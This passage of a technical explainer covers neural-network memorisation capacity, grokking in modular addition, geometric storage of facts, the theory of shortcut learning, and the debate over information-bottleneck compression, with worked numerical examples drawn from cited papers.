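Here θ̂ is the model under study, and θ is a reference model that stands for general knowledge, such as a larger model trained on much more data. H is the number of bits needed to encode x using the models listed. A model that gives a text probability p can encode it in about −log₂ p bits. When both models are available, the encoder uses whichever gives the text the higher probability. If a passage takes 200 bits with the reference model and 150 with the model under study, the model under study has memorised 50 bits of it. If the model under study needed 210 bits instead, the encoder would use the reference model and the score would be zero.

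To measure total capacity, Morris and colleagues trained small transformers on random strings, which have no general patterns to learn. Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. As they added strings, the amount memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. These figures are lower bounds, because the models might have memorised more with a better training procedure.

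The figure differs between studies. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compares it with an earlier estimate of about 2 bits per parameter, which came from synthetic facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed a similar procedure with random labels and another family of transformers, and measured 0.78 bits per parameter.

Even so, the order of magnitude is enough to show that some models can't store all their training text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could store 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues mention a model of that size whose training text takes up about 7 terabytes. If that text could be compressed tenfold, the model could still hold only about 0.5% of it.

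On real web text, the amount memorised rose with the size of the dataset until the model reached its capacity, then fell. Performance on new text got worse as the dataset approached that capacity and improved rapidly once the dataset exceeded it. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model with no room left for individual passages has to share information between them. On the largest datasets, the models completed training passages no more often than passages they had never seen. This result applies to average passages, and the researchers had carefully removed duplicates from the dataset. A model may still store text that appears many times.

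### Grokking: from a table to an algorithm

A network can move from memorising its training data to learning a rule even when it has enough space to store all of that data. In modular addition, a network receives two numbers, a and b, and must output the remainder when a + b is divided by a fixed number, often 113. With 113, there are 12,769 possible pairs. In a common setup, which *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) also uses, the network trains on a random 30% of them, about 3,830, and is tested on the rest. It soon gets every training pair right but nearly every test pair wrong. Thousands of steps later, its test accuracy rises to nearly 100%. Power and colleagues reported this delayed generalisation in 2022 and named it grokking.

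Each answer contains log₂ 113 ≈ 6.8 bits, so the training table contains about 26,000 bits. A network that stores 3.6 bits per parameter could hold the table in 7,300 parameters, and the transformers in these experiments have well over 100,000.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what one such transformer had learned. It adds numbers by rotating around a circle, much as a clock does. On a twelve-hour clock, 9 + 5 is a turn of 270° followed by one of 150°, which leaves the hand at 60°, or 2 o'clock. The network does this at several speeds of rotation ω, each a multiple of 2π/113:

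1. It converts a into cos(ωa) and sin(ωa), and does the same for b.
2. It combines them using the identity cos(ω(a + b)) = cos(ωa)cos(ωb) − sin(ωa)sin(ωb), and the matching identity for the sine.
3. It scores each possible answer c by cos(ω(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is correct, and adds the scores for all the speeds.

A single frequency would barely separate the right answer from the runner-up, which scores cos(2π/113) ≈ 0.998 instead of 1. A wrong answer is unlikely to score that well at several frequencies at once. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), the networks that Nanda and colleagues studied used between three and eight. Besides finding patterns in the weights, Nanda and colleagues removed individual frequencies from the network to check that it relied on the ones they had identified. The network uses one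 algorithm for every input, unlike Othello models, in which researchers have found many narrow rules.

The sudden rise in test accuracy follows a gradual change in the network. Nanda and colleagues divide training into memorisation, the formation of the general circuit, and cleanup, when the network loses the memorised answers. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that the parts of the general algorithm are present before test performance jumps, but noise from the memorised answers obscures them until cleanup.

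### Why the general algorithm wins

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) treats the table and the algorithm as two circuits competing inside the same network. These networks usually train with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so a circuit lasts only if gradients from the loss keep rebuilding it. A circuit is more efficient if it produces equally confident answers with smaller weights. The table needs larger weights with every extra training example, but the algorithm does not. Suppose the table needs 0.1 units of weight per example and the algorithm needs 200 units in total. The algorithm is then more efficient once there are more than 2,000 examples. Generalisation is delayed because gradient descent finds the table faster.

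The theory predicts that a network that has grokked will return to memorising if it is trained further on too few examples, and the researchers observed this.

Later experiments support the view that weight decay is important. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) describes 7,560 training runs on addition modulo 23 with different learning rates and amounts of weight decay. Depending on these two settings, the same network memorised, grokked, fitted the training set and then stopped fitting it, or never fitted it. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) compared ways of updating the weights. Networks trained with several alternatives to ordinary gradient descent fitted the training set but stayed near zero test accuracy for 15,000 passes through the data. They kept more weight in directions that did not affect their answers on the training set. Weight decay would normally remove this weight.

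However, weight decay is not always necessary. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports grokking on modular arithmetic without it, while the overall size of the weights increased. Efficiency is confidence relative to weight size, and confidence may have grown too, so the growing weights don't by themselves contradict the efficiency account. But without weight decay, something else must favour the algorithm over memorisation.

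Whether the algorithm looks orderly also depends on how researchers analyse it. Networks that grok modular multiplication seemed to use a messy mixture of all frequencies. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found a simple structure by relabelling each number as a power of a fixed base. Modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3: 2 = 3², 6 = 3³ and 5 = 3⁵. Multiplying 2 by 6 therefore means adding the exponents 2 and 3, which gives 3⁵ = 5. The network does its clock arithmetic on the exponents, so researchers miss this structure if they analyse the network in terms of the original numbers.

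### Stored facts that form a map

The table for modular addition follows a rule, but many facts do not, such as which city is the capital of which country. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) show in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* that a network can learn a larger structure while memorising arbitrary facts, rather than only storing them one by one.

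Their main example is a graph in which many separate paths of equal length lead out from one central node. A training example gives the network one node and asks for a neighbour. The nodes' names are arbitrary, so nobody could predict one link from the others, and the network has to memorise them all in Feldman's sense. It could do so in two ways:

- In associative storage, each node u has an arbitrary vector Φ(u), and a separate matrix W records the links. The score for v as a neighbour of u is Φ(u)ᵀWΦ(v), and the vectors themselves contain no information about the graph.
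- In geometric storage, the score is Φ(u)·Φ(v), and training arranges the vectors so that nodes close together in the graph have similar ones, even if they never appeared in the same example.

The networks' storage was largely geometric. The vector for the last node on a path resembled the vector for that path's first node more than those on other paths, even in networks trained only on individual links. No training example included the path a node belonged to, although it can be worked out from the links together.

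This arrangement is useful for finding paths. The researchers asked networks to name the first step from the centre towards a given endpoint. With associative storage, a network would have to follow up to ten links backwards before answering. The researchers trained the networks on all the links and on the first step for 75% of the paths. On the remaining paths, accuracy reached up to 100% in graphs of up to 50,000 nodes. Networks failed at the task when the researchers froze their node vectors.

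The usual explanations for why networks find structure don't fit this case well. The geometry appears without training on whole paths and without weight decay or dropout. On small graphs, the same architectures can store the links associatively if the vectors are frozen, so they have enough capacity to do without the geometry. Associative storage is also easier to find. On a tiny graph, gradient descent took two steps to reach it and about 100 to reach the geometry. Associative storage is at most about twice as complex as the geometry, whereas in modular addition a lookup table keeps getting more complex as examples are added.

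Noroozizadeh and colleagues offer a partial explanation based on a simpler model that can only compare node vectors directly. If the matrix A records which nodes are linked, its power Aˡ counts the routes of l steps between them. Each eigenvalue of A measures the strength of one pattern in the graph, and the corresponding eigenvalue of Aˡ is that number raised to the power l. A pattern with eigenvalue 2 is twice as strong as one with eigenvalue 1 in A, but 32 times as strong in A⁵. The strongest patterns therefore describe long-range connections, and in the simple model gradient descent keeps them and gradually removes the rest. The researchers don't know why deeper networks, which could store the links associatively, also develop the geometry.

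Their evidence comes from artificial graphs and fairly small networks, and on the large graphs the networks had to see each link in both directions. It is unclear how much of this applies to facts in ordinary text. Geometric storage also makes recall only approximate, because two nodes can have similar vectors without being linked. The researchers suggest that a model may invent associations as a result.

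## Shortcuts and why training favours them

Unlike memorised answers, shortcuts work on new examples from the training distribution, but Geirhos and colleagues define them as decision rules that fail on examples from a different distribution. A network that recognises cows by the grass around them can correctly label new photographs of cows in fields but miss a cow on a beach.

Whether a rule counts as a shortcut therefore depends on which rule the developer intended, as Geirhos and colleagues accept. If the labels in the coloured-shapes world had been meant to name colours, the learner that reads shape would be the one taking a shortcut.

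### A statistical definition and its gap

Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, give a definition that doesn't mention intentions. They split a model's input into two parts, z_core and z_spurious, which must satisfy

z_spurious ⊥̸ y | z_core in training

z_spurious ⊥ y | z_core in deployment

Here y is the target, ⊥ means "is independent of", ⊥̸ means "is not independent of", and the bar means "given". Given the core feature, the spurious feature still helps predict y during training, but not when the model is in use. Shortcut learning means relying on the spurious feature.

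Tanaka and colleagues studied a model that predicts which of two optimisation algorithms will do better on a numerical problem, using measurements of the problem's scores. Both algorithms only compare candidate solutions as better or worse, so stretching the scale of the scores without changing their order doesn't affect how they perform. The researchers stretched the scores of the test problems at random. A model that used all the standard measurements had an R² (the share of variation it explains) of 0.85 on the original problems but only 0.23 on the stretched ones, although the right answers had not changed. A model limited to measurements that stretching can't affect scored 0.45 on both. A third model, which used measurements of the scores' ranks, scored 0.66 on both, but the ordinary test, on the original problems alone, ranked it below the first model.

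This definition doesn't cover the coloured shapes. In that training set each shape always has the same colour, so colour adds no information about the label once the shape is known, and the first condition fails. A learner can still rely on colour, as the colour reader does.

The definition applies when using the spurious feature lowers the training loss. Suppose 10% of the training labels were wrong, and the experimenter had coloured each object to match its label, even when the label was wrong. Colour would then predict the label every time and shape only 90% of the time, so even an ideal learner would use colour.

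*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) defines shortcuts by how a trained model treats pairs of inputs, so the definition also covers a spurious feature that copies the core feature exactly. If the task is to tell triangles from squares, and each can be red or blue, a model that reads colour gives a red triangle and a blue triangle different labels, and gives a red triangle and a red square the same label. Both judgements are wrong, so its shortcut bias is 1, the maximum, while a model that reads shape has a bias of 0. The definition is very broad. Li, Gai and Zhang prove that any model that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong relies on some shortcut under this definition, and the "feature" can even be the model's own output. The definition is most useful for comparing two features that somebody has already named.

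Most researchers use the terms more loosely, calling a feature core if it determines the label in every distribution and spurious if it predicts the label only in the training distribution.

### The larger of two perfect features

Training can favour a spurious feature simply because it is larger, as in the earlier example of a hidden layer where colour was ten times larger than shape. To see why, suppose the label y is +1 or −1 and every training input is y × (1, 4), where the first number is the core feature and the second is the spurious one. A linear model computes the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and predicts the label from the score's sign.

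Each step of gradient descent moves the weights in the direction (1, 4), because every input multiplied by its label points that way. If the weights start at zero, they stay proportional to (1, 4). The smallest weights that make every score equal the label are (1, 4)/17, so the spurious feature supplies 16/17 of the score. Reversing that feature at test time changes the score to y × (1 − 16)/17 = −15y/17, so every answer is wrong.

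The weights (1, 0) fit the training data just as well and would still work after the reversal. But as a vector they have length 1, compared with about 0.24 for (1, 4)/17, and gradient descent starting from zero never reaches them.

In images, a superficial feature often explains more of the variation in the pixels than the feature the network is meant to learn. Li, Gai and Zhang measured this in a version of Colored-MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits where the network must distinguish 0–4 from 5–9. They coloured 90% of the low digits red and 90% of the high digits green. Colour explained 25.4% of the variance in the raw data, compared with 16.6% for the digit group.

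### Simplicity bias

Simplicity matters as well as size. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, studied features that predict the label equally well but need decision boundaries of different complexity. They measured a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces needed to form its decision boundary. In their simplest feature, negative examples have values below zero and positive ones above, so one threshold separates them. In a "5-slab" feature, the two classes alternate across five bands, so separating them takes four thresholds.

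Shah and colleagues used a dataset with one simple feature and 49 independent, more complex 5-slab features, each of which predicts the label perfectly. To find out which features a trained network used, they replaced a feature's values with values from randomly chosen examples. Scrambling the simple feature reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while scrambling all 49 complex features together changed neither their accuracy nor their confidence. The networks were able to learn the complex features, because they reached 100% accuracy with the same number of training examples when the researchers removed the simple feature before training.

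The same thing happened with pictures. Each picture showed a handwritten 0 above a car or a handwritten 1 above a truck. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit, although one of them, GoogLeNet, could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when the vehicle was the only cue.

In a further experiment, the simple feature was right only 95% of the time, while each complex feature was always right. The networks still used only the simple feature, and scored about 95% on new data. They scored between 98% and 99.9% on their training data, more than the simple feature alone allows. They had probably memorised many of the examples where the simple feature was wrong, even though any one of the complex features would have predicted them all correctly.

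Shah and colleagues also prove a version of the result for a network with one hidden layer and d inputs, of which one is a simple feature, one is a 3-slab feature and the rest are noise. After a few training steps, the weights on the simple feature are roughly √d times larger than those on the 3-slab feature, which have barely moved from their random starting values.

These datasets are artificial, and "simple" has a precise meaning in them only because the researchers built the features separately. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) say that researchers rely on such datasets because there is no general definition of a feature. They give a rigorous account of simplicity bias in networks with one hidden layer.

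### Gradient starvation

A network that has learned the simple feature may not go on to learn the complex one, partly because examples it already gets right have little influence on further training. Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, which for two classes is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ). Here m is the margin, the score multiplied by the label, and a positive margin means a correct answer. An example's influence on the weights is proportional to 1/(1 + eᵐ), which is 0.5 at a margin of 0 and 0.0067 at a margin of 5, about 75 times smaller. Once the network can use colour to classify the red triangles with a margin of 5, they contribute very little to its learning about shape.

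*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation and described how frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. In *Gradient Starvation* (2020), Pezeshki and colleagues showed that a small change in the data can trigger it. They trained a network with 500 hidden units to separate two crescent-shaped groups of points. When no straight line could separate the crescents, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. After they shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line just fitted between the groups, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and a different optimiser did not restore the curved boundary.

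Their formal definition uses the strength sᵢ of a feature i and the trained network's response zⱼ* to another feature j. Feature i starves feature j if

dzⱼ*/d(sᵢ²) < 0

so that making one feature stronger reduces what the network learns about the other. Pezeshki and colleagues prove that the stronger of two coupled features starves the weaker. The proof treats the network's output as a linear function of its weights, an approximation that suits very wide networks whose weights hardly change during training.

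They also propose a remedy, spectral decoupling, which replaces weight decay with a penalty on the squared size of the network's outputs. The penalty stops the network from becoming extremely confident from one feature, so its examples keep supplying a useful gradient. With this penalty, the network learned the curved boundary again. Starvation can still be useful when the dominant feature also holds in the test data, because ignoring weaker features can prevent overfitting.

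### Availability and predictivity

The "strength" of a feature in this theory combines how well it predicts the label with how easily a network can extract it. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separate these properties as predictivity and availability in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*. They generated inputs of 100 numbers from two hidden features, one core and one spurious, and could make either more available by scaling up its contribution to the input. The sign of the core feature matched the label 90% of the time. To measure shortcut bias, they compared a network's reliance on the spurious feature with that of the statistically best classifier, because some reliance is justified when both features carry information about the label.

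Networks sometimes relied on a more available feature over a more predictive one. When a spurious feature was 64 times larger but right only 85% of the time, networks relied on it too much, and deeper networks did so more. Hermann and colleagues found the same preference in pictures of a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features. ResNet-18, a standard image network, favoured the larger object even when it was less predictive. This could help explain why image classifiers rely on backgrounds, which usually cover more pixels than the object.

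Linear models showed little bias in these experiments, unlike in the (1, 4) example, where the two features are perfect copies. With perfect copies, many sets of weights fit, and the size of the features determines which one the model learns. When each feature is sometimes wrong on its own, one particular combination minimises the loss, and a linear model can reach it whatever the scale, by giving a feature that is 64 times larger a weight 64 times smaller. Adding one layer of nonlinear hidden units was enough to produce a bias. Hermann and colleagues also derive this difference between linear and nonlinear models mathematically for very wide two-layer networks, with some further approximations.

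Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, combine the two properties in one condition. Let α be the share of training examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the label, and let βˢ and βᶜ be the strengths of the spurious and core features. In their linearised model, the network learns the spurious feature first if

βˢ(2α − 1) > βᶜ

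Examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the label, a share α of the total, push its weight one way. The rest push it back, which leaves a net share of α − (1 − α) = 2α − 1. Every example pushes the core feature's weight the same way. If the spurious feature is four times as strong as the core feature and agrees with the label in 95% of examples, the net push on its weight is 3.6 times the push on the core feature's weight, so the network learns the spurious feature first. If it agrees in only 60%, the ratio is 0.8 and the network learns the core feature first.

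Changing the mix of examples should therefore change what a network learns. Fazla and Hashemi tested this on Waterbirds, a set of pictures of land birds and water birds where the background usually matches the type of bird. They scored how hard the bird and the background were to learn in each picture, and used the scores to choose 10% of the training set. Ordinary training on this selection raised the lowest accuracy for any combination of bird and background by 11.33 percentage points.

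Availability is harder to isolate in a trained network than in a designed dataset. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a shortcut's measured availability rose as its correlation with the label increased.

### Learning XOR beside a shortcut

Most of these proofs linearise the network, which ignores how its hidden units change during training. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses a network with one hidden layer without this simplification. Each input is a list of d bits, each +1 or −1. The label is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the first two: +1 if they differ and −1 if they match. Neither bit alone predicts the label, and no linear rule can compute it from these two bits. The third bit is the shortcut, which equals the label in all but a minority fraction λ of the examples. The other bits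 are noise. The network trains on a fresh batch of examples at every step.

Training goes through three phases:

1. In a very short opening phase, each hidden unit's weight on the third bit comes to have the same sign as the unit's output weight.
2. The two weights then reinforce each other, and the weight on the third bit grows exponentially. The weights on the XOR pattern can grow at a similar rate, but the third bit has a much larger head start. By the end of this phase the network's answer is simply the third bit.
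3. For most of the remaining training, the majority examples have large margins and contribute little. The third bit's weight grows more slowly, and the shortcut also suppresses the growth of the XOR weights, by a factor that is exponential in the margin.

As d grows, accuracy approaches 100% on the majority and zero on the minority. This takes about as many training examples as the network would need to learn XOR if the third bit were absent. The third phase works much like gradient starvation.

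The theorem depends on the minority being very small. Minority examples contradict the shortcut, so they still produce strong gradients, and the proof requires their share to shrink towards zero faster than 1/log d. LaBonte and Muthukumar expect a different outcome if the share stays fixed. The weight on the third bit then overshoots and shrinks again. In simulations with a large enough minority, several hidden units went on to learn XOR, while others kept the shortcut.

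They also derive how long this takes for an idealised case with a single hidden unit. The shortcut settles at a margin of log((1 − λ)/λ), where the majority and minority examples push it equally hard in opposite directions, and the XOR weight then grows at the rate 2λ(1 − λ)log((1 − λ)/λ). If the XOR weight starts at 0.01, it overtakes the shortcut after about 13 units of training time with a 10% minority, 59 with a 1% minority, and 404 with a 0.1% minority. A whole network can take longer. In one simulated run with 100 bits, ten hidden units and a 10% minority, the shortcut still suppressed XOR.

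### Whether noise in training helps

Li, Gai and Zhang are more optimistic about ordinary training methods. Networks usually train on mini-batches, small random groups of examples, so each step is a noisy version of the step the full dataset would give. They claim that this noise favours core features, while training on the full dataset at every step favours shortcuts.

They model training as a game in which each example is a player. An example can mainly update either a part of the network that handles the core feature or a part that handles the shortcut, and its payoff is the reduction in its own loss. Strategies with higher payoffs spread, though examples occasionally switch at random. The core strategy can have the highest payoff if every example adopts it, but the shortcut is safer while the population is mixed. With full batches, all the examples end up using the shortcut. With random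 mini-batches, the few examples that use the core strategy sometimes land in the same batch and get high payoffs, and in the long run the core strategy takes over.

The two results don't contradict each other, because they rest on different assumptions. LaBonte and Muthukumar start their XOR network from random weights and derive what its hidden units learn. Li, Gai and Zhang assume that separate core and shortcut subnetworks have already formed, which gives the core feature a starting advantage that the XOR network never gains when the minority is tiny. The XOR network is also trained on mini-batches, but the proof requires them to be so large that their noise is negligible, so the theorem doesn't show what small batches would do.

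The experimental support for the claim about noise is limited. On Colored-MNIST, Li, Gai and Zhang found less shortcut bias with smaller batches. In a direct comparison, full-batch training gave 97.10% accuracy on new data from the same distribution, and batches of 128 gave 98.06%. Colour alone gives only 90%, so both networks had learned a good deal about the digits. The one-point gap doesn't show how they would do with the colours reversed. In Shah and colleagues' experiment with a 95% reliable simple feature, the networks ignored the complex features even after a search over batch sizes, learning rates and other settings for the best accuracy. Mini-batch noise is therefore not enough in general to make a network learn the core feature.

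### Learned but not used

A network that relies on a shortcut may still have learned the core feature in its earlier layers. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, proposed a method that depends on this. It freezes every layer except the last, then retrains the last layer on examples in which the spurious correlation doesn't hold. Examples the network wasn't trained on are safer, because the frozen layers may have memorised the labels of the training examples.

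In the (1, 4) example, suppose a hidden layer passes on both numbers unchanged. Two new examples, y × (1, 4) and y × (1, −4), are then enough to repair the last layer. Fitting both requires w₁ + 4w₂ = 1 and w₁ − 4w₂ = 1, so the weights must be (1, 0), which use the core feature alone. If the hidden layer passed on only the second number, no single weight w could fit both examples, because it would have to satisfy both 4w = 1 and −4w = 1.

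Li, Gai and Zhang found the repairable case on Colored-MNIST. They froze a trained network and retrained its last layer twice, once to predict the digit group and once to predict the colour, with a penalty for using many units. Of the 32 units in the last hidden layer, the digit task used three and the colour task used one other. LaBonte and Muthukumar found a similar division in simulations with a larger minority, and they take this as support for last-layer retraining.

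When exceptions to the shortcut are extremely rare, their theorem gives the opposite result. The XOR weights hardly grow beyond their small random starting values, so a new last layer has little to use. The proof by Shah and colleagues describes the same situation for the 3-slab feature, in data with no exceptions to the simple feature. In such cases the developer has to retrain the earlier layers too, on data with enough exceptions for the model to learn the core feature.

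## The argument that redundant variables need not be learned

If a shortcut is always right in the training data, a network that never learns the core feature loses nothing by it during training. A general argument extends this to every variable that adds nothing to what the network already represents about its target:

1. The training loss depends only on the network's outputs.
2. The best possible outputs depend on the input only through a sufficient representation, one that keeps all the information the input carries about the target.
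3. If the network already represents a variable A, and a variable B adds no information about the target beyond what A gives, then representing B as well can't improve the best outputs.
4. Training therefore doesn't reward the network for representing B, and may penalise it for carrying the extra information.
5. So a single-task learner need not represent B, or any variable irrelevant to the label.

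The first three premises are close to mathematical facts. The fourth is a claim about how training behaves, and researchers have argued about part of it since 2017.

### Counting in bits

The entropy H(Y) of a variable Y measures uncertainty about it in bits. Eight equally likely shapes have an entropy of log₂ 8 = 3 bits. The mutual information between X and Y is the amount by which learning X reduces the uncertainty about Y:

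I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

Here H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains for someone who knows X. The conditional mutual information, I(Y;B|A) = H(Y|A) − H(Y|A,B), measures how much learning B reduces the average uncertainty about Y for someone who already knows A. B is redundant given A if I(Y;B|A) = 0.

In the coloured-shapes training set, where the label Y is the shape and each shape has its own colour, the quantities are as follows.

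| Variable | Its entropy | Information about the label | Added information, given shape | Added information, given colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 3 bits | 3 bits | 0 | 0 |
| Colour | 3 bits | 3 bits | 0 | 0 |
| Position | 4 bits | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Shape and colour together have an entropy of 3 bits, because each determines the other. With 4 bits of position, the latent variables behind a training picture have a total entropy of 7 bits, which matches the 128 combinations in the training set. Predicting the label takes 3 of these bits, so a network can drop the 4 bits of position.

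The rows for shape and colour are identical. Each is redundant given the other, so the argument implies that the network can skip either one, and gives no reason to keep shape rather than colour. Redundancy also depends on the data distribution. If the experimenter reassigns the colours at random, colour carries no information about the label and shape carries 3 bits.

The third premise follows from a short calculation. If a network minimises the cross-entropy loss and its representation is T, the lowest average loss it can reach is H(Y|T) bits per example. Adding B to a representation of A changes this to

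H(Y|A,B) = H(Y|A) − I(Y;B|A)

which equals H(Y|A) when B is redundant. The condition has to hold exactly. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 10% of the labels are wrong and each object's colour matches its label. If the errors fall evenly on the seven other shapes, knowing the true shape leaves 0.75 bits of uncertainty about the label. Colour removes all of it, so the loss rewards a network for learning colour even if it has learned shape perfectly.

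A variable B that is useless by itself may still be needed alongside A. A footnote in *Many Perception Tasks are Highly Redundant Functions of their Input Data* (Ramesh, Bisulco and colleagues, 2024) contrasts two cases. If Y is the exclusive-or of two random bits, A and B, neither bit alone carries any information about Y, but together they determine it. Then I(Y;B) = 0 and I(Y;B|A) = 1 bit, so a network that dropped B would fail. If A and B are instead both copies of Y, each determines Y by itself, and either one is redundant given the other.

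### Sufficient and minimal representations

A network computes its representation T from the input X alone, so T can't contain more information about the target Y than X does. T is sufficient if it contains as much, meaning I(Y;T) = I(Y;X). It is minimal if it has the smallest I(X;T) of all sufficient representations. On the training distribution, the full reader's representation is sufficient but carries 7 bits about the picture. The shape reader's and the colour reader's representations are sufficient and minimal, and carry 3 bits each.

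Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek turned this idea into an optimisation problem in 1999, the information bottleneck. In the form that *Neural Estimation of the Information Bottleneck Based on a Mapping Approach* (2025) gives, the problem is to find

min I(X;T) subject to I(Y;T) > I₀

where the minimum is over all ways of producing T from X, and I₀ sets how much information about the target T must keep. Raising I₀ towards 3 bits in the coloured-shapes world forces T to identify the shape. With a requirement of 2 bits, T could merge the eight shapes into four pairs and carry only 2 bits about the picture.

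Even solving this problem perfectly would not favour a model that reads shape over one that reads colour. In the training pictures, shape and colour carry the same 3 bits, so the two models score identically on both quantities. Minimality removes position and the random speckle, but it can't separate a core feature from a spurious one that copies it.

### "Need not" and "will not"

The full reader has the same loss as the shape reader, so the first three premises show only that a network may leave position out. The conclusion that it *will* do so requires something in training that removes unneeded information. *Information Bottleneck and its Applications in Deep Learning* (2019) points out that the ordinary loss has no term for this.

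Other parts of training might push a model to drop redundant variables. In the linear networks of Braun and colleagues, the solution with the smallest weights drops the input directions that the task doesn't need, so weight decay should favour dropping them. But small weights don't always favour dropping a redundant variable. In the earlier example with two perfect features of sizes 1 and 4, the smallest weights that fit the data use both.

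The argument also applies only to the layer from which the network computes its answer. An earlier layer may need an object's location to find its outline, even if later layers don't use the location. The argument also covers tasks other than classification. A model that predicts the next move in a game could represent two positions identically if they allow the same next moves, even though play may continue differently from each.

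### Redundant variables and redundant neurons

A redundant variable is different from redundant coding, in which several units of a network carry the same information. A shape reader could store its 3 bits in three on-off units, or copy each bit to ten units. Copying makes the coding highly redundant but adds no variables. A shape reader that uses one group of units for shape and another for position represents an irrelevant variable, position, without any redundant coding.

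Dropout can reduce the information a network carries about an irrelevant input while increasing the overlap between its hidden units. Proca, Rosas and colleagues (2022), in *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks*, trained small networks with two hidden layers of ten units either to copy the first of two input bits and ignore the second, or to compute the exclusive-or of the two. They dropped units with probabilities of 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. With more dropout, the hidden units carried more overlapping information in both tasks. The copying networks also carried less information about the irrelevant second bit, while the exclusive-or networks kept information about both bits.

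Proca and colleagues suggest that a network at risk of losing units has to store important information several times, which leaves less room for anything else. The copies made the networks more robust, and those trained on the copying task with dropout kept working until the researchers had removed more than half of their units. These findings support the idea that noise in training can penalise irrelevant variables. They don't show what happens to a redundant variable such as colour, because the second bit in the copying task had no connection to the answer. A network might even keep colour as a backup for shape.

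### The claim that networks compress

Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby made the strongest claim for the fourth premise in 2017. They trained a small network with tanh units, whose outputs lie between −1 and 1, to sort 4,096 equally likely input patterns into two classes. A pattern carries 12 bits and its label at most 1, so the network could discard at least 11. They tracked how much information each layer held about the input and about the label. Both increased during what they called the fitting phase. Then, during a much longer compression phase, the information about the input decreased while the information about the label stayed high. They argued that the randomness of mini-batch training causes this compression, and that compression explains why networks generalise.

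*On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (Saxe, Dapello and Kolchinsky, 2018) reproduced the result with the original code and then changed one thing at a time. When ReLU units replaced tanh, the network's information about the input only rose. Tanh networks trained on the full dataset at every step, which removes the randomness from the updates, compressed about as much as before. Tanh networks trained on 30% of the data compressed while overfitting, and linear networks generalised well without compressing. In these experiments, compression was neither necessary nor sufficient for generalisation.

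The difference between tanh and ReLU comes from how the information is measured. In a network without noise, two different inputs almost never produce identical activations. If a layer gives each of the 4,096 input patterns its own activations, it contains all 12 bits of information about the input throughout training, however close together those activations are. For continuous inputs, the information is generally infinite. To get a useful number, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided the range of each tanh unit into 30 equal bins and treated all activations in a bin as the same.

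Saxe and colleagues show the effect with a single unit whose input follows a bell curve. When the weight is very small, most activations are near zero and fall into few bins. As the weight grows, they spread out, and the measured information can approach log₂ 30 ≈ 4.9 bits. When the weight is very large, nearly every activation is close to −1 or 1 and falls into one of the two outermost bins, so the measured information drops towards 1 bit. A ReLU unit has no upper limit, so its positive activations keep spreading over more bins. The networks themselves do not bin their activations, and it is unclear whether their later layers lose the information that disappears under binning.

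One of their experiments bears more directly on the fourth premise. They gave a linear network 100 inputs, of which 30 determined the target and 70 did not. The network's total information about its input never went through a compression phase, but its information about the 70 irrelevant inputs rose and then fell while the network was still learning the relevant ones. Irrelevant inputs that reach the output increase the error, so gradient descent tends to suppress them. Irrelevant information that later layers ignore does not increase the error, and neither does a redundant variable that agrees with the correct answer, so reducing the error does not require suppressing either.

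### Later measurements

Later researchers found compression without tanh, but not consistently. Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019), in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, used bins that adapt to the activations and observed compression with several kinds of unit. The amount of compression varied greatly with the random starting weights, and a penalty on large weights increased it. Only compression in the last layer correlated with better generalisation. *Information Bottleneck Theory on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reported no compression phase in standard image networks, even with tanh units.

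The results still depend on the measure. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) found compression only for tanh networks when it used the standard measure, but for every type of unit it tested when it used a new one. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) attributes the inconsistent findings to estimators of mutual information, which are very sensitive to their settings when a layer has many units.

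The evidence that weight decay plays a role is stronger. *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (2025) connects the loss of unneeded information to neural collapse, a late stage of training in which a network's representations of examples with the same label draw together. If all red triangles end up with nearly the same representation, it can hold little information about their position. In the paper's experiments, stronger weight decay made both changes happen sooner, though the loss of information sometimes came slightly after the collapse.

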